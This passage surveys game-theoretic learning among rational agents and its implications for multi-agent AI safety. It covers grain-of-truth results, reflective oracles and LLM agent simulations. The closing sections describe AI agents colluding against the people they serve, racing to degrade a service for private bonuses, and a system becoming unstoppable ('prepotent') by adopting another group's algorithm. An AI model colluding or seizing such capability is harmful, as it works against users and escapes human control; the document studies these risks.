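The economist Ken Binmore compared such difficulties to the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop. Each of his players chooses a decision procedure, which takes a description of the opponent's procedure and returns an action. An ideal procedure would return a best response to every opponent, but Nachbar explains why no procedure can do this in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the matcher wins 1 from the other if the coins match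 and loses 1 if they differ. If both players had ideal procedures, their choices would be best responses to each other, but whatever they show, one player would have done better by showing the other side. Letting the procedures randomise does not solve the problem either.

The difficulty arises because the other player's best choice depends on what the agent itself does. If the agent acts on a forecast of its rival's behavior, it can make that forecast wrong, because a rival that forecasts well will anticipate the action and may respond to it. When the other player is a near-copy of the agent, the agent's own choice may even be evidence of what the other will choose.

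A Bayesian can answer much of this. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that respond to its actions, so they already include worlds that react to what it does. Any Bayesian player can likewise assign probabilities to its opponents' complete strategies, including strategies that learn, instead of to single moves. The robots failed because they considered only opponents that never learn. The answer works only if the player's beliefs cover the strategies its rivals use.

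### The grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, and choose strategies that maximise their expected discounted payoffs given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in this case the players learn to predict future play, and their play comes ever closer to that of a Nash equilibrium.

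A tiny probability is enough for a Bayesian player. Suppose the player gives the true strategy a probability of one in a thousand. It then gives any sequence of moves at least a thousandth of that sequence's true probability. Its forecasts have to improve, because if they stayed bad, the probability it gave to the observed moves would keep shrinking relative to their true probability and eventually fall below a thousandth of it.

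The grain of truth problem is to find beliefs of this kind that don't assume the answer. For two players, it asks for a set of strategies for each, S₁ and S₂, and beliefs b₁ and b₂, such that

b₁(s) > 0 for every s in S₂, and b₂(s) > 0 for every s in S₁

S₁ contains a best response to b₁, and S₂ contains a best response to b₂

Each player can then play a strategy that the other considers possible. A single Nash equilibrium meets both conditions if each set contains only that player's equilibrium strategy, but the players would have to know the equilibrium in advance. The sets should therefore also cover many kinds of opponent. These demands are hard to meet together, because a player that considers more kinds of opponent possible needs a more versatile strategy to do well against them, and that strategy must also be in its own set.

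Kalai and Lehrer give a small set of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let gₜ be the strategy that follows grim trigger for t rounds and then defects whatever happens. The set consists of g₀ (which always defects), g₁, g₂ and so on, plus grim trigger itself, which has no time limit.

Take the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for betraying a cooperator and 0 for being betrayed) and a discount factor of 0.6. Suppose each player gives grim trigger a probability of 1/2, g₀ 1/4, g₁ 1/8, g₂ 1/16 and so on. A player that defects at once meets a cooperator with probability 3/4, so it expects 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 in the first round. It gets 1 per round after that, which is worth another 1.5, for a total of 4.75. A player that cooperates once and then defects expects 2.25 in the first round, 0.6 × 2.875 = 1.725 from the second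 and 0.9 from the rest, or 4.875 altogether. In general, putting off defection by one more round pays if

3 × δ × q > 1

where q is the probability, given that nobody has defected yet, that the other player will cooperate in both this round and the next. At the start q is 5/8 and the left side is 1.125. Each round of cooperation makes it likelier that the opponent is using grim trigger, so q rises and waiting pays even more later on. The best response is therefore never to defect first. Grim trigger does exactly that, and is worth about 5.36.

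Both players then use grim trigger, which both considered possible, and cooperate forever. After ten rounds, each gives a probability above 99.9 percent to the other using grim trigger. If one of them had started out far more pessimistic, its best response might have been g₀, which is also in the set. Both would then have defected from the second round on and learned to expect that, but the pessimist would never have found out how long the other would have cooperated. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict what will happen but may stay wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

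The set works because its strategies are so limited. Each one defects forever once either side defects, so a player only has to choose when to defect, and the set already contains a strategy for every possible choice.

### Why richer sets fail

Nachbar shows how easily this fails in repeated matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility some positive probability. A sensible player would observe the other's first move and then exploit it, but none of the three strategies responds to what the opponent does.

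Say both players show heads in the first round. The matcher concludes that the other player may always show heads, and stays with heads. The other player reasons in the same way and switches to tails. Having now seen both heads and tails, the matcher is certain that it faces a coin-tosser. Every choice is equally good against a coin-tosser, so it may as well keep showing heads. It then loses every round because the other player keeps showing tails, but it remains certain that the next move is a fair toss.

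Adding the clever strategy to the set doesn't solve the problem, because exploiting this larger set takes a cleverer strategy still. Nachbar proves that this happens for a whole class of sets and games. In his first version, two players repeat a known game forever, discount the future, observe every move and play best responses to their beliefs. He requires the sets of strategies to be "neutral", which means roughly that

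- the sets don't depend on the game's payoffs,
- the same criteria determine both players' sets,
- a strategy stays in the set if its actions are merely relabelled,
- giving a player more actions doesn't shrink its set, and
- for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a non-random version.

Most limits on complexity produce neutral sets, such as the set of all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds, or the set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out. When the sets are neutral, no beliefs let the players both learn to predict every strategy in the sets and find best responses within them. The theorem covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does), provided the players are impatient enough. In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it holds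 however patient the players are.

The proof uses what Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls an evil twin. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a non-random strategy for the matcher is a strategy for the other player that always shows the opposite of what the matcher will show. If the sets are diverse enough, they include this twin, and by assumption the matcher can learn to predict it. The matcher would then expect to lose 1 in every round, although tossing a coin would give it an average of 0, so its strategy isn't a best response. The same is true of every non-random strategy in the set, since each has a twin, and Nachbar shows that randomising strategies also fail.

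*Beliefs in Repeated Games* also replaces neutrality with a weaker diversity condition and extends the result to players who only approximately maximise. For the result to hold at every level of patience, the payoff a player can guarantee with one fixed action must be lower than the payoff it can get by responding well to an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. In matching pennies these payoffs are −1 and 0. The theorem does not apply to impatient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is their best response whatever they believe.

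Someone could reject the diversity condition instead. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that rational players can meet this weaker condition and learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Nachbar himself claims only that nothing rules out a failure to learn.

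Dean Foster and Peyton Young prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, rational players cannot learn to predict each other's behavior. They place no restriction on beliefs or learning rules, so rejecting a diversity condition does not avoid the result. They assume instead that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Their example is matching pennies with an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips as prizes, where neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

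Consider players who care only about the present round. If one is certain to show heads and the other predicts this, the other also has a definite best choice. The first player should foresee that choice and would want to change its own whenever it stood to lose. The players can't both make definite choices and both predict well, so at least one must intend to randomise. But a strict maximiser randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected utility, given its forecast. At any point in the game, only finitely many histories are possible, and so only finitely many forecasts. How much a player likes chips or milk shakes can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of exact equality is zero.

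Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future, with any discount factors below one. They take a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every action with positive probability. Before play starts, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The players know this distribution and their own payoffs, see every move, and base their forecasts only on observed play. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero. The players forecast the probabilities with which their opponent intends to choose each action, rather than the actions themselves.

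Their proof assumes that players maximise exactly. It doesn't apply to players who sometimes randomise between actions that are almost equally good, as real programs might well do. The result also covers only what the players themselves can predict. An outside observer may still find that the frequencies of heads and tails settle near their equilibrium values.

### Which part of the objection holds

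Kadane and Larkey were right that once an agent has probabilities for what others will do, it can't do better than maximise expected utility given those probabilities. None of these theorems gives it a reason to play its part in an equilibrium when it expects the others not to play theirs.

Their advice is weaker on where the probabilities come from. When the environment is a fixed but unknown program, AIXI can start with almost any initial probabilities, because its hypotheses include the truth and evidence will eventually favor it. This guarantee doesn't extend to a world that contains its equals, because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer can run a second AIXI. Giving it a longer list of computable opponents would not help, for much the same reason that longer lists of strategies didn't help the players of matching pennies. To treat other rational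 agents as part of the environment, a theory needs a set of possible environments that includes them. The first general solution relied on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle.

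## Can rational learners form consistent beliefs about one another?

If two programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither ever halts. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem by using an oracle, an imagined device that a program can consult to find out what other programs will do without running them. The best-known kind, the halting oracle, can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. But a program with a halting oracle can't, in general, predict other programs that use the oracle too. The paper therefore defines a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

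### An oracle that may answer at random

The programs in this theory output 0 or 1, and they may toss coins and consult the oracle along the way. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it means "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle O replies 1 for yes and 0 for no, under two rules:

if P(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty

if P(M outputs 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty

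If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

This freedom keeps the oracle consistent even when a program does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. Suppose a program M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, M would always output 0, and if it always said no, M would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer randomly, which the rules allow only when the probability that M outputs 1 is exactly one half. It meets this condition by saying yes half the time. Other questions about M have definite answers. For example, the probability that M outputs 1 is above 0.4 and not above 0.6.

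The rules have to hold for all programs at once, including programs that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle with this property exists, using an extension of Kakutani's theorem, which Nash had used to prove that games have equilibria. The two problems are closely related. The oracle's answers must fit what the programs do, which itself depends on the answers. Similarly, each player's strategy in an equilibrium must be a best response to the other players' strategies. For suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also construct a game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers.

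### Agents that model their equals

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by asking a single question. Scale its utilities so that they lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that simulates the result of each action, giving utilities u₀ and u₁, and then outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

On average this is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with a probability above one half, and acts on the answer. If the environment contains other agents of the same kind, E refers to their programs, which refer back to E. This causes no infinite loop because each agent only queries the oracle and never runs E.

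The game of peace and strike shows what happens when two such agents meet. (Mutual peace gives each side 3, a mutual strike gives each 1, and a lone striker gets 2 while its victim gets 0.) Let action 1 be peace, and let q be the probability that the other side stays peaceful. Peace is worth 3q and striking is worth 1 + q. After dividing the payoffs by 3 to scale them, E outputs 1 with probability

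((2q − 1)/3 + 1) / 2 = (q + 1) / 3

The oracle can answer both agents' questions consistently in three ways, which are the game's three Nash equilibria. If it tells both to stay peaceful, q is 1 and E outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so "peace" is the correct answer. If it tells both to strike, q is 0 and the probability is 1/3, so "strike" is correct. If it tosses a coin for each, the probability is exactly one half, so a coin toss is allowed.

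Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions correctly, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin, the oracle supplies the randomness. The agents reach an equilibrium even though they treat their rivals as ordinary parts of the environment. But they know each other's programs from the start and play only once, so they have nothing to learn.

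### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly and don't know each other's strategies. They observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers possible. Kalai and Lehrer's set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which consists of grim triggers with different time limits, is an exception, but just adding tit for tat to the set puts the best response outside it.

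The new set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle. This includes all computable strategies, because a program can ignore the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) later gave a more complete version of the construction.

The set also contains best responses, partly because every program on the list defines a complete strategy. Some programs may never produce an output, so the probabilities of their actions add up to less than 1. Nobody can remove all of these programs, because no program can recognise them all. The oracle makes removing them unnecessary. Its answers must be consistent with one another even for programs that may not halt, and in effect they assign the missing probability to one action or another.

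A Bayesian player gives each of these strategies some positive weight and averages their predictions. It finds how likely each program is to take each action by asking the oracle whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within a thousandth. A program with the oracle can therefore compute the average, so the average also belongs to the set, a property AIXI lacks.

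The player must then choose the best action. It can estimate each action's value as precisely as it likes by looking further ahead, because discounting limits how much the remaining rounds can matter. But no estimate can show that two actions are exactly equal in value, so the player uses the oracle to compare them, as in the single game. If one action is better, the oracle identifies it, and if they are equal, either answer will do. The best response is therefore another program with access to the oracle, and every player follows a strategy that the others considered possible from the beginning.

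Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about rational learning then applies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game that is repeated forever, with payoffs the players know and play they can fully observe, Bayesian players with beliefs of this kind eventually play almost exactly as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. This holds for every ε, however small. Leike and his coauthors reached the same conclusion in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove it quite correctly. The earlier paper also required players to know that the others were Bayesian, which is unnecessary. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up playing almost as if they were tossing fair coins, although a Bayesian never expects to gain by randomising.

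### How the construction escapes the impossibility results

Nachbar's theorem assumes that the set contains a non-random version of every strategy that randomises. The oracle's set breaks this condition. If we number all the programs, we can define a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle which action program t is more likely to take and then takes the other one. A non-random version of this strategy would have to be somewhere on the list, say at number 500. In round 500 it would have to take the opposite of its own action, which is impossible.

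Foster and Young proved that players can fail to learn if small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, change their payoffs. Programs can compute almost none of these amounts exactly, but the oracle's set allows only computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the probability the oracle assigns to programs that don't halt can influence a player's beliefs. The oracle can thereby make two actions exactly equal in value, which a strict maximiser needs before it will randomise.

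Restricting payoffs to computable numbers loses little, since real programs store payoffs as finite strings of digits. The adjustment of beliefs is harder to accept as a description of real agents, because nothing tunes their beliefs until their choices are exactly balanced.

### When the players don't know the game

Leike and colleagues show that a grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn what game they are playing. Their example is a repeated game of matching pennies in which the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Neither player knows the rules or even that there is another player. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and could win every round by always showing heads. The other player wins one third and could win every round by repeating tails, tails,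 heads.

Both players can nevertheless be perfect Bayesians who give the truth a positive probability. Each starts out almost certain that if it departs from its pattern, it will never receive anything again, so it prefers to keep winning one round in three. Because neither player ever tries anything else, neither sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

The remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to that hypothesis's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true, instead of acting on the average of all its hypotheses. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. An agent that gives a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that showing tails is the better choice will act on it about one time in twenty and find out whether it is right.

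The length of "a while" depends on the discount factor. The agent follows its chosen hypothesis until only a small fraction of the total weight of future rewards remains. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, less than half of that weight is left after seven rounds (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) and less than a tenth after 22. The agent gradually lowers the fraction, so it follows later hypotheses for longer.

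Leike and colleagues study players who all use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can produce. They prove that in any computable game, and for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response approaches 1 over time. The game may be one long interaction in which nothing repeats, and the players need not be aware of each other at first. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

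This theorem has a serious weakness in dangerous games, because it compares what an agent can expect with the best it could still achieve from its present situation. If an agent's experiment has provoked permanent retaliation and nothing it could do now would help, the agent still counts as playing a best response. The theorem is therefore compatible with experiments that ruin everyone. In the game of pennies, the Bayesians' fear was groundless, and Thompson sampling would have corrected it. But where a single wrong action really does cause a permanent loss, an agent that uses Thompson sampling may try that action, while a Bayesian who believes it causes the loss will avoid it.

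### What the solution costs

Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but prove that computers can approximate it, because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the correct answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. For example, a program can guess "no" when asked whether another program will ever halt, then change its guess to "yes" if the other program halts. Its guess will eventually be right and stay right, but someone who still reads "no" after a year can't tell whether it will change.

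The algorithm for approximating the oracle builds a table of answers, starting with one question. At each stage it adds another question and specifies the probabilities more finely. It then runs the relevant programs for a limited number of steps to check that the answers are consistent, and backtracks if it cannot extend the table. By stage ten, the table covers ten questions with 1,025 possible probabilities each, which makes about 10³⁰ possible tables, though the search doesn't have to visit all of them. Ten questions are still far too few for an agent that needs ten just to estimate one probability to within a thousandth.

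Another difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle, which more computing power would not change. Suppose that in the game of peace and strike, everyone should stay peaceful under one agent's oracle and everyone should strike under the other's. Each oracle is consistent for its own users. The first agent then stays peaceful and the second strikes, just as when a trusting player meets a suspicious one. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming a shared oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Copies of one AI model may come closer to sharing an oracle than models from rival companies.

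Researchers have since varied the construction. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a related oracle for agents that predict a universe that includes themselves.

### Language models as learners

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts this line of work to agents built on large language models. Such models choose their words partly at random, so Kang treats them as samplers rather than exact maximisers. In each round, an agent samples one possible opponent strategy according to its current beliefs and plays a best response to it. The method resembles Thompson sampling, but its hypotheses are about the opponent rather than the whole environment.

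Sampling costs the agent little once it is fairly sure what it faces. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss compared with a true best response is at most the probability that two independent draws from its beliefs would differ:

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²

where p(g) is the probability the agent gives to strategy g. If it considers two strategies possible and gives them 90 and 10 percent, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99 and 1 percent, it is at most 0.02.

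Kang proves that under the following assumptions, play almost surely comes within any chosen ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays there:

- The players repeat a game forever, know their payoffs and see every move.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, which includes the one its opponent is actually using.
- As play goes on, each agent becomes sure of the opponent's strategy, or at least of everything about it that affects the agent's own best plan.
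- Each agent carries out the plan it has selected.
- The game doesn't belong to a class, identified by Norman, that includes rock-paper-scissors.

An extension of the theorem allows agents to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations.

The second assumption is again the grain of truth. Leike and his coauthors constructed a set of strategies that has this property, while Kang assumes it. This is a strong assumption when the list of strategies is short, because an opponent that samples and learns follows a complicated strategy, and that entire strategy has to be on the list. The theorem applies to language models only to the extent that they meet these conditions.

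Kang also tested the method in simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two copies played each other for at least 200 rounds, and after that each round was followed by another with a probability of 0.75. There were five games, with 20 runs of each:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones
- a game in which two firms can take turns running price promotions
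- a game between a helper and a recipient who can work or shirk
- a "lemons" game, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it

Each agent used one of three procedures. In the simplest, the model chose its action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and responded to that prediction. In the third, called sampling, the model picked from a list a strategy the opponent might be following, and the agent then simulated how several of its own strategies would fare against that strategy.

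In the first experiment, Kang measured how often the players' actions in rounds 190 to 200 were consistent with any of the equilibria under consideration. Every procedure scored 100 percent in every game, except direct choice, which scored 0 in the lemons game. These scores overstate the procedures' success because mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counted as a success just like mutual cooperation, though it gave each player a payoff of 0 per round instead of 3.

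In the second experiment, the prompt described a particular cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Only play that matched this pattern counted towards the score. Direct choice and predicting the next move both scored 0 percent in all five games, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the players never cooperated with each other in the final rounds of any run. The sampling procedure scored at least 99.5 percent in every game. In a third experiment, the agents no longer knew the payoffs in advance and saw only noisy values of their own payoffs. The table shows how often the players followed the cooperative pattern.

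| Game | Sampling, payoffs known | Sampling, payoffs unknown | Direct choice, payoffs unknown | Predicting the next move, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Price promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Lemons | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

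The difference between the procedures fits the theory. An agent that looks only one move ahead sees no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the reward for cooperating comes later. But the simulations don't show that language models come to cooperate on their own, because the prompt told both players which pattern to follow and to trust the other to do the same. Kang describes the experiment as a test of whether a model can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. The players were also copies of one model with matching instructions, which is about the easiest case for coordination.

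### Reaching an equilibrium and reaching a good one

These convergence theorems apply equally to good and terrible equilibria. In the game of peace and strike, an oracle that tells both sides to strike satisfies the same rules as one that tells both to stay peaceful. Kalai and Lehrer's players, with their grim triggers, can likewise settle into permanent cooperation or permanent defection. The outcome depends on what the theorems take as given, such as the oracle or the players' initial beliefs. In Kang's simulations, it depended on the prompt.

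A proof that two AI systems will converge to a Nash equilibrium shows that neither system could then do much better by changing its strategy alone. This can be true of two systems that have locked each other into permanent conflict, so the proof does not show that the systems are safe.

Giving up the demand for complete and consistent beliefs doesn't solve this problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. Such an agent keeps testing simple hypotheses about how to obtain high rewards, and follows the ones whose predicted rewards it receives. This avoids the contradictions that arise when an environment contains a description of the agent. But the paper's result about interactions between these agents is a folk theorem, and folk theorems typically allow a wide range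 of outcomes, both good and bad.

The most direct proposal for closing the gap is to build the choice of equilibrium into the oracle. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed a reflective oracle that picks a Pareto-optimal set of answers when several sets are consistent, meaning that no alternative would make one of the agents involved better off without making another worse off. In the game of peace and strike, it would pick answers that lead both sides to stay peaceful. According to the introduction to cooperative oracles, only the interests of agents whose programs refer to each other would count, so an outsider who wanted two players to defect against each other could not influence the choice.

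Such an oracle can choose only among answers that are consistent with what the programs do. If two ordinary maximisers play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only consistent answer, so the oracle must give it. Pareto-optimality also leaves conflicts over how to divide gains unresolved. In the game of Chicken, one equilibrium gives the row player 7 and the column player 2, and another gives them 2 and 7. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the criterion does not determine which player should yield.

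## Can well-designed AI systems still produce a disastrous outcome together?

A rule for choosing the best equilibrium doesn't help in a game whose only equilibrium is a bad one, such as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that giving each AI system goals very close to humanity's isn't enough to avoid such games. In their example, two AI agents want almost exactly what people want, yet the only equilibrium gives people the worst outcome available.

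### A race to the bottom

The two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality q is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about q. The agents care about q too, but the one that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus, ε. This might happen if, say, a company rewarded whichever agent was cheaper to run. An agent's payoff is

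q + ε, if it chose the lower quality

q + ε/2, if both chose the same quality

q, if it chose the higher quality

Conitzer and Oesterheld set ε at 4. If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one of them drops to 6, the quality of the service falls to 6, but that agent now collects the whole bonus and gets 10. The same temptation exists at every level above 0:

| Both choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one level gets | Its partner then gets |
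|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

The partner, still at 7, does best by going even lower, to 5, which gives it 9. The first agent then drops to 4, and so on. They stop only at 0, where an agent that raised its quality alone would lose its half of the bonus and gain nothing. Each agent ends up with 2 instead of 9, and people get a service of quality 0 instead of 7.

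The agents can also reach 0 by reasoning about each other, without going through these steps one at a time. Choosing 7 is never a best response, whatever an agent expects its partner to do. An agent that knows its partner is rational can therefore rule out its partner choosing 7, and then 6 is never a best response either. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every choice but 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning algorithms would also end up at 0 if they considered only the learner's own payoff.

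Trust doesn't help either. In the game of peace and strike, a player who trusts the other side does best by staying peaceful, but in this game, an agent that is certain its partner will choose 7 does best by choosing 6. The economist Kaushik Basu introduced this game in 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma.

### How small a bonus is enough?

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale from 0 to 7, so it is a stretch to call these agents almost perfectly aligned. If the bonus were 1, the race to the bottom would never start. Two agents at 7 would get 7.5 each, and one that dropped to 6 would get only 7. In general, if s is the step between neighbouring quality levels, dropping one level changes an agent's payoff by

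ε/2 − s

An agent that undercuts gains the other half of the bonus but loses one step of quality, so undercutting benefits it only if half the bonus is larger than the step. If half the bonus is smaller, every pair of equal choices is an equilibrium, from 7 and 7 down to 0 and 0. The agents then only have to coordinate on the best one.

Conitzer and Oesterheld respond by making the steps smaller too. Suppose the bonus is 0.02 and quality can vary in steps of 0.005, which gives 1,401 levels from 0 to 7. Half the bonus is 0.01, twice the size of a step, so the only equilibrium is still both agents choosing 0. An agent's payoff now never differs from q by more than 0.02. The same method works for any bonus, however small, so the agents can be arbitrarily close to perfectly aligned and the only equilibrium will still be 0 for both.

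But the temptation shrinks along with the bonus. In the version with 1,401 levels, the first agent to drop below 7 raises its payoff from 7.01 to 7.015. If both agents ignored differences smaller than 0.01, they would stay at the top. More closely aligned agents must therefore maximise more exactly for the disaster to happen. The need for such exactness may offer some protection today, but that protection could weaken if more capable systems maximise more exactly.

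Repetition would also help. If both agents use a grim trigger, choosing 0 forever after any undercutting, they can stay at the top as long as 9 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/8, an even lower threshold than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Is this just imperfect alignment?

One reply is that good alignment should include concern for joint results. The two agents' payoffs always add up to 2q + ε, because undercutting only moves the bonus from one agent to the other. An agent that valued its partner's payoff as much as its own would therefore have no reason to undercut. Partial concern may be enough. If an agent counts its partner's payoff at a fraction λ of its own, dropping one level changes its total by

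(1 − λ) × ε/2 − (1 + λ) × s

For the original game, with a bonus of 4 and steps of 1, this comes to 1 − 3λ. Undercutting is no longer worthwhile once the agent gives its partner's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own. Smaller steps raise the weight required. With the same bonus and steps of 0.1, it would have to be above 0.9.

On this view, the agents were badly aligned, because their goals included a bonus that no human cared about. That is fair, but it makes alignment harder to check. A designer who tested one agent alone would find that it always preferred a better service, because the flaw appears only when the agent has a partner to undercut.

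Conitzer and Oesterheld offer another reading of the game that the reply doesn't cover. Each agent could be perfectly aligned with a different group of people, and the groups' interests could conflict slightly. The bonus then reflects something people really want. An agent that gave weight to the other group's interests would serve its own group less faithfully, so its designers would have to decide how much loyalty to give up.

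### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents in a team have exactly the same goal, so they face only coordination problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls their failures to coordinate "miscoordination". The two agents in the service game are not a team, because each wants the bonus for itself.

Members of a team can often solve their problem by talking. One announces what it will do, the others fit in with it, and nobody has a reason to lie or break the arrangement. But they need time to communicate, and they have to notice that there is something to agree on. Hammond and colleagues simulated a failure to coordinate with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other to follow an Indian convention of pulling over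 to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 scenes, while models without this training failed in only 2. The researchers had taught the models incompatible rules, so the failures aren't surprising, but they show how two drivers can block an ambulance when both are trying to let it through.

Copies of one model would avoid such clashes of convention, but they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three agents check a document and each overlooks one error in ten. If their oversights are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three could miss one in ten. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a shared failure like this is hard to spot because it looks like agreement.

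Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases in which agents with different goals miss a possible Pareto improvement. The term covers wars, lawsuits and the overuse of a shared resource. In a simulation they describe, language models had to manage a lake of fish, a common pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54 percent of the time. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

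Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of someone else. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9 percent where they had competitors, and by 28 percent in markets with only two competitors. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. This can happen without developers intending it, because pricing software can learn that collusion is profitable.

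Motorists benefit when petrol stations undercut each other, but the users of the service in Conitzer and Oesterheld's game are worse off when the agents do the same. Neither the motorists nor the users are players, so a Pareto improvement for the agents can make people worse off. Teaching AI systems to cooperate with one another is therefore not always safe.

### Why one success leads to many systems

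Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a practical reason to study these problems early. They describe using AI as delegation, and observe that most technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt with one person or institution delegating to one AI system. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that this arrangement won't last if somebody learns to delegate well to a powerful system. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about what to do with the system. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and other developers will try to reproduce its abilities. If the thesis is right, researchers will need to solve the problem for many systems soon after they solve it for one.

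Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it, and becomes what they call prepotent, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as humanity has and nobody can stop it. Neither group built such a system by itself, and neither took steps to make the combination safe.

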